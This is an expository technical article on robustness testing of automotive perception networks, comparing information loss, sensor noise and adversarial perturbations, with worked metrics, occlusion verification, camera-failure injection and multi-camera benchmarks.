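# Information loss, noise and adversarial perturbations as tests of perception networks

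## How a modification test works, and the three families

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of a scene. In cars, the data are mostly camera images. The output may be one label for the whole image, a set of boxes around objects, or a segment map, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. Developers train the network on recorded images, but they also need to know how it behaves on images unlike those. Nobody can record every combination of light, weather, dirt and camera fault, so engineers modify existing images and check whether the output stays correct.

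A modification is a change made to test a perception network, and modifications fall into three families. Information loss removes or hides part of the signal, as when a parked van covers half a pedestrian or a frame never arrives from the camera. Noise changes values at random, without regard to the network. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a given network fail, within a stated limit on the size of the change. An engineer who has tested a network against one family needs to know how well the result predicts performance against the other two.

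### From a labelled image to a verdict

A small test from 2020 contains all the steps. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues started with a street scene from Berkeley DeepDrive, a public collection of driving images. They added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The variance of the curve sets the strength of the noise, and they used 0.001. They then ran the object detector YOLOv4 on the image with and without the noise and compared the two outputs. With the noise, YOLOv4 labelled an ordinary sign as a traffic light. It also detected a car below the sign that it had missed without the noise. The requirement was that the output stay the same for any variance up to 0.067, so YOLOv4 failed the test.

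A full-sized test repeats this over thousands of images and replaces the comparison by eye with a score. For classification, the score is usually accuracy, the share of correct labels. Segmentation tests use the overlap between predicted and true regions, and detection tests use average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. Deciding whether the network passes then requires a threshold. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require the score on modified images to be at least as high as the score on the originals.

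The car that appeared under noise looks like an improvement, but the 2020 test counted it as a violation because it compared the detector's output with its output on the clean image and penalized any difference. The 2022 work separates two possible references. Correctness-preservation compares the output with the true label. Prediction-preservation compares it with the network's output before the change, which requires no labels, but a network can also score well by repeating its mistakes.

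A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a single counterexample shows that the network violates the requirement, but however many images it passes, it could still fail on untested ones.

### The right answer after the change

Every modification test assumes that the tester still knows the right answer after the image has changed. This is easy with mild noise, since a pedestrian with grainy pixels is still a pedestrian in the same place. Other modifications change the right answer. If the whole image shifts ten pixels to the left, each box should keep its class and size (the 2020 paper calls such outputs invariant), but its position should shift with the image (equivariant). A requirement therefore has to specify whether each output should be invariant or equivariant.

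Other modifications leave no usable answer. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) discarded flipped images and images in which the road had left the frame, because a failure on them would mean nothing. For segmentation, they excluded all affine transformations, including shifting, scaling and rotation, because they judged it infeasible to move the label map with the image, pixel by pixel. In principle the same formula can move both, so this practical decision doesn't show that rotated images are untestable.

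The 2020 proposal uses human performance to decide how strong a modification may be before the assumption no longer holds. Under this standard, a network should withstand any change that would not alter what a person perceives. To find the limit for noise, a program raises the variance step by step and uses an image-quality formula, based on research into human vision, to check whether the noise has become visible. For the street scene, this gave a variance limit of 0.067, which may be too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 0.26, a quarter of the brightness range, and most people would see it. The test used a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the network's failure would still count under a much lower limit.

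The 2022 follow-up based its limits on tests with people instead of the formula. About 2,000 participants looked for cars in images altered by eight transformations, including frost, defocus blur, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. The limits use a scale called "visual change", on which 0 means no perceived loss of quality. For frost, a network's accuracy must not fall at visual changes up to 0.84, and its share of unchanged predictions must not fall at changes up to 0.91. These changes are far larger than the nearly invisible ones that much robustness research had studied.

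The scale only applies to changes that locally amount to a weaker signal plus Gaussian noise. It doesn't cover a van blocking the view of a pedestrian, and the 2020 paper leaves open how to set a limit for shadows that cover part of an object. Human limits are therefore best worked out for noise and least worked out for information loss, which is also where the correct answer first becomes doubtful.

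Asking a few colleagues is an easier way to set the limit. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a software library for testing driver assistance systems. Three assessors independently increased the strength of each modification until they could no longer tell what a driver ought to do. The strongest permitted setting is just below that point, and five equal steps lead up to it.

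### Average case and worst case

A score over many modified images can answer one of two questions: how often the network is right on typical modifications, or on how many images no allowed modification can make it wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the first as

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\,\big].$$

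Here $x$ is an image with true label $y$ from the data distribution $D$, $f$ is the network, and $c$ is a modification from a distribution $C$. The inner part is the accuracy under one modification, and the outer part averages this accuracy over modifications to give the average-case robustness. $C$ should approximate how often each modification occurs in the world, so giving fog and sensor noise equal weight assumes that they are equally common, which may not have been checked.

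For the worst case they give

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a change that the tester adds to the pixels and $b$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size the change may have. Read literally, the formula looks for one single $\delta$ that does the most damage when added to every image alike. That is a real kind of attack, but a weaker one than the usual definition has in mind. The usual form lets the attacker choose a fresh change for each image:

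$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le b\big).$$

The score depends heavily on whether the modification is chosen once for all images or separately for each image. Suppose there are ten images and ten allowed modifications, and each modification fools the network on exactly one image, different each time. The average-case score is 90%, and the most damaging single modification also leaves 90% of the images correct. But every image has a modification that fools the network, so worst-case robustness in its usual form is 0%.

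*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes a complementary measure, "adversarial frequency", which is the share of images for which some change within the budget alters the label. Worst-case robustness is one minus this share, leaving out the images that the network misclassified to begin with. In practice nobody can try every $\delta$, and an attack that finds no error may have missed one, so testing by attack gives either the exact worst-case robustness or an overestimate.

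### Measuring the size of a change

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for a norm, a measure of size. Three are common. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $L_0$ counts the changed pixels. ($L_0$ is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, though the literature treats it as one.) Take an image of three grey pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255:

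| Modified image | Change | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 154, 204 | +4, +4, +4 | 4 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 103, 150, 196 | +3, 0, −4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 100, 150, 140 | 0, 0, −60 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

An $L_\infty$ budget of 4 allows the first two changes but not the third, while an $L_0$ budget of 1 allows only the third. The norm therefore determines whether the test covers faint changes spread over the whole image or drastic changes confined to a few pixels. Wang and colleagues report a study in which networks defended under $L_\infty$ did worse under $L_0$ than undefended networks, so a budget means little unless its norm is also given.

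Norms are also a poor measure of how different two images look. An image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same after a shift of one pixel, although every pixel has changed by the full 255. For rotations, shifts and changes of light, researchers usually state the angle, distance or brightness instead of a norm. Natural corruptions, which arise without an attacker, are mostly described by a severity, which runs from 1 to 5 in the widely used ImageNet-C benchmark. Severities and norms have no common unit, so a severity of 3 cannot be compared directly with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4.

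### How earlier work divides modifications

The field has no standard way to divide modifications into families, and safety engineers have tended to group them broadly. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, name five weaknesses of neural networks in highly automated driving. One of these, "lack of robustness", covers all three families, including dust, dirt, raindrops and smashed insects on the sensor, data packets lost to a buffer overflow, and adversarial attacks. Weather and lighting go mostly under another weakness, lack of generalization, so a raindrop on the lens is classified separately from the rain behind it.

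Vision researchers have used finer categories. In *Improving Robustness of Feature Representations to Image Deformations using Powered Convolution*, Sun, Ozay and Okatani (2017) separate "signal processing loss" from "statistical noise". Blur and JPEG compression count as signal processing loss because they discard fine detail, while random noise and salt-and-pepper noise count as statistical noise. Occlusion and geometric transformations are two further groups.

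PerturbationDrive has eight categories for its 38 static modifications: noise, blur and focus, weather, distortion, affine transformations, graphic patterns, colour and tone, and generative. The list goes back to the 2025 study, which began with a search that returned 2,943 papers and grouped what it found by visual similarity or by computing technique. Neither criterion has to do with whether signal is lost. A few modifications show how far the schemes diverge:

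| Modification | Sun and colleagues | Hendrycks and Dietterich | PerturbationDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | signal processing loss | digital | noise |
| Blur | signal processing loss | blur | blur and focus |
| Salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise | statistical noise | noise | noise |
| Contrast change | – | digital | weather |
| Covering patch | occlusion | – | graphic pattern |

Anyone who reads that a network is "robust to noise" has to look up whether JPEG compression was in the test.

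According to Wang and colleagues, the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 (2020) divides robustness differently, into adversarial robustness, which concerns security, and corruption robustness, which concerns safety. Corruption is "optimization-free", meaning that no one has searched for the change that does the most harm. Lost signal and noisy signal both count as corruption.

### Two questions behind the families

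The classification schemes disagree because they mix two criteria. A modification can be classified by its effect on the image, which is to remove signal or alter values, or by whether it is chosen without regard to the network or to make the network fail. Information loss is defined by its effect, adversarial perturbation by how it is chosen, and noise by both, since it alters values at random. The families can therefore overlap, and awkward cases are easier to describe using both criteria.

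Dirt on a lens blocks light from part of the scene, and no processing of that frame can recover the blocked part. The network has no influence on where the dirt lands. Dirt is therefore a form of information loss, although Sämann and colleagues describe it as noise on the sensor.

Salt-and-pepper noise is harder to classify because it both removes information and adds false values. It turns scattered pixels black or white, erasing their original values. Sun and colleagues classify it as noise but describe it as randomly dropping values, up to 20% of the pixels in their version. It differs from a plain gap because nothing marks the false values, so the network has to infer which values are false. A camera with a record of its dead pixels, by contrast, can mark them or fill them in. The usual label is noise because the pixels are chosen at random and given false values.

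Fog is a natural corruption of mixed type. It pulls all pixel values towards a uniform grey, which alters the values when the fog is thin and gradually removes signal as it gets denser. If fog leaves a tenth of the contrast, two surfaces with the values 100 and 104 will differ by 0.4, and a camera that stores whole numbers may record the same value for both.

An adversarial sticker on a traffic sign also removes signal, because it covers part of the sign. It is adversarial because its pattern was computed to fool a network. A blank sticker of the same size in the same position is a useful control. If the network also fails on the blank sticker, covering that part of the sign was enough to cause the failure, and the pattern may have added nothing.

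Some test tools deliberately combine natural-looking modifications with positions chosen to target the network. PerturbationDrive can place synthetic raindrops on the parts of the image that the network relies on most, as shown by a saliency map (a map of each pixel's influence on the output). Sun and colleagues had earlier used saliency maps to aim occlusions, testing them on images that all their models had classified correctly. On ImageNet photographs, pasting in patches cut from other images produced 15.3% errors in their baseline network, while occlusions aimed with a saliency map produced 14.0% when filled with noise and 17.5% when black. On photographs of scenes, the corresponding figures were 9.7%, 12.2% and 14.2%. The comparison is rough because the covered areas and fillings differed, but aiming added a few percentage points at most. Aiming a modification at an influential region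 is much weaker than searching for a change that causes an error.

### What one score for several families hides

In 2018 researchers at the institute fortiss in Munich, with a colleague from the car supplier Denso, proposed a score that runs across the families. The "adversarial confidence loss" of Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, applies a list of modifications $T_1, \dots, T_n$ to every test image, keeps the one that lowers the network's output most, and averages the drops:

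$$M_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{In}|}\sum_{x \in \mathrm{In}}\ \min_{i}\,\big[\,NN(T_i(x,\epsilon)) - NN(x)\,\big].$$

$\mathrm{In}$ is the set of test images, $NN(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted strength of the modification. The list of modifications can range from simple rotation to attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the network's error. The paper's example tries three modifications on a picture of a car. FGSM lowers the probability of "car" the most, from 0.91 to 0.69, so the image contributes −0.22 to the average.

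The score keeps only the largest of the three losses, so it works as a quick warning, but an engineer can't use it to decide what to repair. A second network could also lose 0.22 under FGSM and almost as much under rotation and distortion, where the first loses hardly anything, and the two would get the same score. Fixing the second network's weakness to rotation would not change its score, because the FGSM loss determines it. The metric also takes the worst result from a short list of changes, which is a milder test than taking the worst of all changes within a budget, and it uses the same symbol $\epsilon$ for quantities as different as an angle and a pixel value.

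The same group's toolbox, *nn-dependability-kit*, reports each modification separately. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) used seven modifications to test a network trained on German traffic signs. Over the complete data set, the weak points were FGSM, which is an adversarial attack, and snow, while haze and fog caused a maximum loss close to zero. Even grouping the results into "adversarial" and "natural" would have hidden the difference between snow and fog. Results on a single image can also mislead. On a sign for the end of a no-overtaking zone, Gaussian noise cut the confidence in the right answer from 100% to 16.6% and changed the classification, so an engineer who saw only that image would start by working on noise.

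Newer work tends to report each family in a separate column. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), an undefended classifier reached an accuracy of 0.00 under PGD, an attack that repeats small FGSM-style steps, 0.46 under obstruction and 0.59 under Gaussian noise. One variant of the proposed defence raised these to 0.13, 0.48 and 0.70. A worst-of-three score would show the rise from 0.00 to 0.13 but hide that accuracy under obstruction had barely changed. The strength settings for the three tests were 0.16, 1.5 and 4, each on its own scale, so the gap between 0.46 and 0.59 does not establish that this network is more robust to noise than to obstruction. A stronger noise setting might have reversed the order.

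## Information loss: missing, hidden and discarded signal

To remove part of an image, a tester needs a mask, which marks the pixels to remove, and a fill value to put in their place. If $m_{ij}$ is 1 where the mask removes a pixel and 0 where it keeps the pixel, the modified image is

$$x'_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,v_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the original value and $v_{ij}$ the fill. Values of $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 describe a pixel that something covers only in part. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, work through a square image of four pixels with the values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 below, where 0 is black. A black patch over the top right pixel changes 0.6 to 0. If the patch slides down by half a pixel, it covers half of each pixel on the right, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36.

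The formula applies to a van in front of a pedestrian, dirt on the lens, dead pixels and dead rows. For a failed camera, the mask covers the whole image, and for a lost frame, the whole image at one moment. Overexposure and compression instead discard signal by giving different values the same value. If a camera fault triples the brightness, pixels of 100 and 150 both end up at the maximum of 255 and can no longer be told apart from that image alone. Blur and fog are partial losses that weaken detail without hiding any one region.

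### Why the fill value matters

An ordinary image file has no value that means "missing", so every removed pixel must still hold some number. A black square hides what was behind it, but it also adds four sharp edges and a flat dark surface. If the network then fails, the cause may be the lost signal or the added shape. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) studies how blacking out pixels can distort such tests. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model that seems to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of the part of the image still visible. It also warns that filling the gap with a fixed colour, such as the mean, does not necessarily remove information, because the gap's outline can reveal what was there.

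The textbook suggests blurring the region or inpainting it, which means filling the gap with plausible surroundings. This suits a study of which pixels a network uses, but it can spoil a safety test. If inpainting replaces a whole pedestrian with road, the image shows an empty road, and "no pedestrian" becomes a reasonable output. The fill in a safety test should therefore imitate the fault under test. A real van has edges too, for example, so a test of occlusion by vans should include them.

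### Removing patches from photographs

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each photograph in the ImageNet validation set into 196 square patches, blacked out a random selection, and checked whether the networks still labelled it correctly. With half the patches blacked out, the convolutional network ResNet50 was 0.1% accurate, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, was 70% accurate. A larger version, DeiT-B, still labelled 37% of the images correctly with 90% of the patches blacked out.

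A convolutional network builds its description from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each one relates to all the others. In the main experiment, the black squares coincided exactly with the transformer's patches, so every patch was either intact or entirely black. To check whether this alignment explained the result, Naseer and colleagues shifted the masks, changed the patch size and removed single pixels. The transformers stayed ahead of the convolutional networks, although one transformer, ViT-L, lost much accuracy when the masks no longer lined up with its patches. The gap between the two kinds of network narrowed considerably with very large patches.

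Another of their experiments helps show the effect of the black fill itself. They shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a 224 by 224 black image. The whole photograph stayed visible, though it lost some fine detail. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet50 only about 5.4%. The smaller object may account for part of the drop, but the result suggests that large black areas reduce ResNet50's accuracy even when the whole object is visible. Its 0.1% accuracy in the main test is therefore poor evidence that the missing half of the image was essential.

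Training, as well as architecture, affects how accurate a network is under occlusion. *MixPro* (2023) changed how the training images were mixed and raised DeiT-S's accuracy at every level of occlusion in the same patch-removal test.

The share of removed pixels is also a rough measure of how much information is lost. In a variant of the test, Naseer and colleagues used a second transformer to find the salient foreground, and they note that half of the foreground information may lie in a tenth of the pixels. A report of "50% occlusion" therefore needs to specify what the percentage refers to.

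### Occlusion sensitivity

Random masks show how a network copes on average, but not which part of a pedestrian it depends on. To find that part, a tester slides one small patch across the image and watches the network's confidence. Cheng and colleagues built a metric on this test:

1. Run the network on the intact image and note the class it gives to the object.
2. Cover one position with the patch, run the network again and record the probability of that class.
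3. Repeat this for every position and arrange the probabilities in a heatmap.
4. Mark a position as "hot" if the probability there falls below a chosen threshold.
5. Count the positions at which the patch covers part of the object, and work out what share of them is hot.

An object detector produces many boxes, so in step 2 the tester takes the highest probability of the correct class among the boxes that overlap well with the true one. If $P_{\text{hot}}$ is the set of hot positions and $P_{\text{obj}}$ the set of positions on the object, the metric is

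$$M_{\text{OccSen}} = \frac{|P_{\text{hot}} \cap P_{\text{obj}}|}{|P_{\text{obj}}|} = \frac{5}{30} \approx 0.17.$$

In the paper's example, a pedestrian takes up 30 positions in the heatmap, and the five hot ones are all on the head. A small obstruction covering only that sixth of the pedestrian could therefore cause an error, so the obvious next test is a pedestrian whose head is behind a signpost. Another four hot positions lie outside the body. A companion metric, the share of hot positions that are on the person, is therefore only 5/9, which suggests that the network also relies on the background.

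The result depends on the size of the patch, its fill and the threshold, so two networks can be compared only under the same settings. A low value is also weak evidence of how a network handles large occlusions, because it may tolerate a small patch anywhere on the body and still miss a pedestrian whose entire lower half is behind a car.

### The worst position and the worst fill

A tester can use the same sliding patch for a worst-case test, which checks whether the patch changes the label at any position. If the patch is always black and moves by whole pixels, the tester can try every position. A 5 by 5 pixel patch, for example, fits into a 28 by 28 image in 576 positions. If the patch can lie between pixels or take any shade, there are infinitely many cases, and the tester needs a proof to show that none of them changes the label.

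OccRob checks whether any occlusion of a specified kind can change the label a classifier gives an image. It builds a small network that takes the position, size and colour of an occlusion and outputs the occluded image, then joins this network to the front of the classifier. A solver searches the combined network for input values that change the label. If it finds them, the tester gets the failing image as a counterexample. If it finishes without finding any, it has proved that no occlusion of that kind changes the image's label.

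Guo and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits on 30 images. Its 600 hidden units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When each pixel in a 2-by-2 patch could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the verification tool proved 28 images robust and found counterexamples for the other two. With 5-by-5 patches and changes of up to 0.40, eight images were robust. On a traffic-sign network, the number of robust images fell from 13 out of 21 with the smaller patches and changes to 2 out of 21 with the larger ones. Proofs of robustness took about two to six minutes on average.

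A change of 0.05 leaves the digit visible beneath the patch, so the milder tests resemble a small adversarial perturbation confined to a window more than an object blocking the view. OccRob can also check occlusions that replace the covered pixels with one uniform shade. All the networks in the study were fully connected and had at most 1,300 ReLUs, so they were far smaller than the detectors used in cars.

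The fill partly determines whether such proofs could ever be quick. Guo and colleagues claim that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks even when all covered pixels share one value. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows. They conclude that the problem must be equally hard because it is a special case of one already known to be NP-complete. But a special case can be easier, so their proof does not establish the claim, though it may still be true.

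Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found that the fill affects how hard it is to verify binarized networks, whose hidden units output only −1 or +1. If every covered pixel can take its own value, verification is NP-complete. To prove this, they let the patch cover the whole image and treat each pixel as a logical variable, bright for true and dark for false. They then construct a network that evaluates a logical formula, so finding a fill that changes the label means finding values that make the formula true, a classic NP-complete problem.

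Checking a patch takes much less work when it is filled with one uniform value $c$. At a fixed position of the patch, the input to each unit in the first hidden layer has the form $mc + q$, where $m$ and $q$ are fixed numbers, so the unit's output can switch only at $c = -q/m$. In Goyal and Dutta's example, two units receive $2c+2$ and $2c+3$, so they switch at −1 and −1.5. These points divide the possible values of $c$ into three intervals. Within each interval, the outputs of the first layer stay the same, and so do those of later layers, so testing one value per interval covers every possible $c$. A first layer with $N$ units needs at most $N+1$ tests per position, which can be done in polynomial time.

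The shortcut depends on units that switch between two constants. A ReLU's output can keep changing as $c$ changes, so later layers can add more switching points, and the result does not transfer to ordinary perception networks. Even where the shortcut works, a proof for uniform fills covers a plain strip of tape but not mud, leaves or a patterned sticker.

### Injecting camera failures

A sliding square is convenient to analyse, but cameras fail in more varied ways. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through the parts of a vehicle camera, from the lens to the image processor, and listed how each could fail. They then imitated the failures in 130 configurations and ran six object detectors on street images from KITTI, a public driving data set. For the four detectors that use a single camera, these were the average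 precisions for cars:

| Failure | Imitation | Mean over the configurations | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | clean images | 86–89% | – |
| Dirt | 36 overlaid images | 84–88% | 74–78% |
| Scratched or broken lens | 16 overlaid images | 82–87% | 60–72% |
| Rain on the lens | 5 overlaid images | 67–74% | 21–41% |

The ranges run from the weakest detector to the strongest. For dirt, the lowest values are more informative for safety than the means, which look harmless but depend on which overlays the researchers happened to collect. A car may have to drive for some time with the same dirt in the same place. Even 500 dead pixels, or several black lines across the image, lowered average precision by at most four points, from 88% to 84%.

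Ceccarelli and Secci also injected 17 failures into a simulated car that steered by its front camera. With clean images, the car had four collisions in 150 runs. It coped fairly well with dead pixels, although the researchers note that even 200 dead pixels, about 0.3% of each small image, affected the number of collisions. Most collisions happened in turns, where the car needed to see the shape of the road as well as the vehicle ahead.

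Some runs succeeded with a completely black image because the road was straight and clear and the car kept driving. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination and failed if it collided or ran out of time, so a car that detected the black image and stopped would have failed.

### The double verdict

An information-loss test should therefore give two verdicts. As long as the image contains enough signal, the output should stay right. When it no longer does, the system should report that it cannot see. The correct response changes with the amount of signal left:

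| Signal left | Right output | Wrong output without warning | Report that the view is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | pass | failure | false alarm |
| Too little | lucky guess | failure | pass |

Accuracy alone can rank the worse system higher. Suppose that 60 of 100 test images are still readable. System A classifies 57 of them correctly and guesses on the other 40, getting ten right by luck. System B classifies 55 of the readable images correctly and flags all 40 others as unreadable. A's accuracy is 67% and B's is 55%, even though the two perform almost equally on readable images and only B indicates when an image is unreadable.

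An object detector usually returns an empty list of boxes when its view is lost, which is also what it returns for an empty road. Without a separate signal for a lost view, the car's other systems cannot distinguish the two cases.

Ceccarelli and Secci note that software can readily detect an entirely black or white image, and that a camera that sends nothing is probably easy to notice too. The loss is harder to detect when a pedestrian is half covered, because the image as a whole looks normal. The tester also has to decide how much of the pedestrian must be visible to count as enough, and the human limits given by Hu and colleagues do not cover objects that block the view.

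### Lost cameras and lost frames

In cars with several cameras, a network often combines all views into one top-down map of the surroundings. *RoboBEV* (2023) introduced two tests for such networks. "Camera Crash" removes the same cameras throughout a sequence, while "Frame Lost" drops individual images at random, so a network with memory can still use the last image from the same camera.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) extended the benchmark. Its Camera Crash test removes two, four or five of the six cameras in the nuScenes driving data, and its Frame Lost test drops each frame with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. Averaged over the three severities, 22 camera-only detectors kept between 53% and 71% of their score on clean data in Camera Crash and between 48% and 65% in Frame Lost.

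These figures are surprisingly high for a test that removes more than half of the cameras on average. The reason is how the nuScenes Detection Score is calculated. Half of the score is mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision for each object type, which falls when the detector misses objects. The other half rates the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of only the objects the detector finds, so a detector that misses most of the traffic can still do well on that half.

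Results on memory of earlier frames were mixed. Xie and colleagues conclude that long temporal information makes detectors more robust. Under lost frames, the detector SOLOFusion kept 51% of its clean score when it used a long history and 56% when it used a short one. But its clean score was higher with the long history, so its absolute score under lost frames was also higher, at about 0.25 against 0.22.

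Adding a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, creates a different weakness. When Xie and colleagues turned every camera image black, the mAP of the camera-lidar detector BEVFusion fell from 68.5% to 62.5%. When they removed all lidar points outside the 90 degrees in front of the car, its mAP fell to 7.9%, although the cameras still worked. Its overall detection score fell less sharply, from 0.71 to 0.33, and so understates how many objects the detector missed. With no lidar points at all, none of the detectors in the comparison could operate.

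A version of BEVFusion trained on camera images alone reached an mAP of 35.6%, so the images contained enough signal to find many of the objects that the combined network missed. This comparison is a practical way to apply the first verdict. If a second network can find objects in the remaining signal, the loss of signal does not explain why the first network missed them.

More recent detectors depend less on any one sensor. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports an mAP of 70.6% with camera data missing. Randomly masking cameras during training also made *MIC-BEV* (2025), a detector for roadside cameras, more robust. Its developers found that in some of the remaining failures, the network gave too little weight to a camera with a useful view, while in others no available view contained enough evidence.

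The effect of losing a camera also depends on how much the cameras' views overlap. *A Multi-Drone Multi-View Dataset and Deep Learning Framework for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) tested drones that watched the same pedestrians from several sides. Detection accuracy stayed above 80% with about six cameras left, but with about two it fell to roughly 45% on the simpler data and 36% on the more complex data. The paper describes this as graceful degradation, although 36% accuracy would hardly be usable in a car.

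Camera views overlap less on cars. *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026) found that three types of detector lost about half their performance without the left side camera. *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026) describes the loss of that camera as comparatively mild and found the largest drop when both front cameras failed. With both front cameras out, the standard detector PETR reached an mAP of 3.86%, while a version adapted to the distorted side views reached 17.45%. Because the results for the side camera differ, the test is worth repeating on each vehicle's own cameras and network.

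According to *SARFusion* (2026), many methods for combining cameras and lidar still deal mainly with failures defined in advance. The paper's detector estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene and selects the camera, the lidar or both for each possible object. This helps when one sensor still has a clear view, but when neither does, the detector also needs to be able to report that.

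## Noise and other natural corruptions

Noise leaves the whole scene in view but makes some or all of the pixel values wrong, usually without any sign of which ones or by how much. When something covers part of an image, by contrast, the pixels around it are still correct. The pattern of noise errors depends on where in the camera they arise.

### Where noise arises in a camera

In a typical camera sensor, each pixel turns light into electric charge, the charge into a voltage and the voltage into a number. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, write the recorded image $D$ as the clean image $I$ plus the noise from these steps:

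$$D = I + N_{\text{shot}} + N_{\text{read}} + N_{\text{row}} + N_{q}.$$

Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, so even under constant light the number that reaches a pixel varies from one exposure to the next. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average has a standard deviation of 100, or 1% of the signal. With 100 photons the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the signal, so dark scenes look grainier. Even a perfect sensor would have shot noise, as *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out.

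The electronics add read noise while converting the charge to a voltage and reading it out. This noise roughly follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Row noise also comes from the read-out, but it shifts all pixels in a row by the same random amount, which produces horizontal stripes. Quantization noise, $N_q$, is the rounding error from converting the voltage to a whole number.

Testers mostly use simpler formulas, which they apply to finished images. With pixel values $x$ from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the four common ones are:

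| Noise | Modified value $x'$ | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $x + n$, with $n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | sensor electronics, most visible in low light |
| Shot (Poisson) | $k/c$, with $k \sim \text{Poisson}(cx)$ | random arrival of photons |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | 0 or 1, each with probability $p/2$; otherwise $x$ | bit errors, defective pixels, faulty memory |
| Speckle | $x(1+n)$, with $n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | laser and radar images; in cameras, roughly, pixels of unequal sensitivity |

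Speckle is the least realistic type of noise for ordinary cameras. Differences in sensitivity between pixels do produce errors that grow with brightness, but these errors stay the same from frame to frame, whereas a test draws new speckle for each image. Speckle also grows faster with brightness than shot noise does. If a pixel becomes four times as bright, the standard deviation of its shot noise doubles, while that of its speckle quadruples.

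In the shot-noise formula, $c$ is the average number of photons that a white pixel receives. A copy of the ImageNet-C code in the software library YAMLE sets $c$ to 60 at the lowest severity and 3 at the highest. At $c = 3$, a white pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of about 0.58, more than half the brightness range, before the program clips values outside that range. Impulse noise in the same code replaces between 3% and 27% of the values.

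The test formulas treat every pixel separately, and except for impulse noise, their errors average out to zero before out-of-range values are clipped. Neither property holds well in the dark, where errors can form stripes across many pixels and shift the average. A sensor gives a small reading even without light, and the camera subtracts a stored "black level" to correct for it. If the stored level is wrong by one unit and the software then brightens the image a hundredfold, every pixel is off by 100 units and dark areas take on a false colour, often purple. Mohammadi and colleagues found that this error was a main cause of colour shifts in their low-light images. They studied how to clean up images, so their results don't measure how many mistakes a perception network would make. A night test that adds only Gaussian noise leaves out both the stripes and the colour shift.

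### Blur and fog

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If a row of one-pixel stripes has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, and the blur gives each pixel a weight of one half and its two neighbours a quarter each, every value becomes 0.5 and the stripes disappear. A broad shape such as the side of a lorry would only get softer edges. Blur therefore removes fine detail first, which matters most for distant pedestrians and the digits on traffic signs.

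Fog and haze lower the contrast and add light. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by mixing each pixel with the haze colour $C_f$:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C_f,$$

where $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (only haze). Suppose a pedestrian's jacket has the value 0.2, the road behind it 0.4 and the haze 0.8. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the jacket rises to 0.5 and the road to 0.6. Both are brighter, and the difference between them has halved from 0.2 to 0.1.

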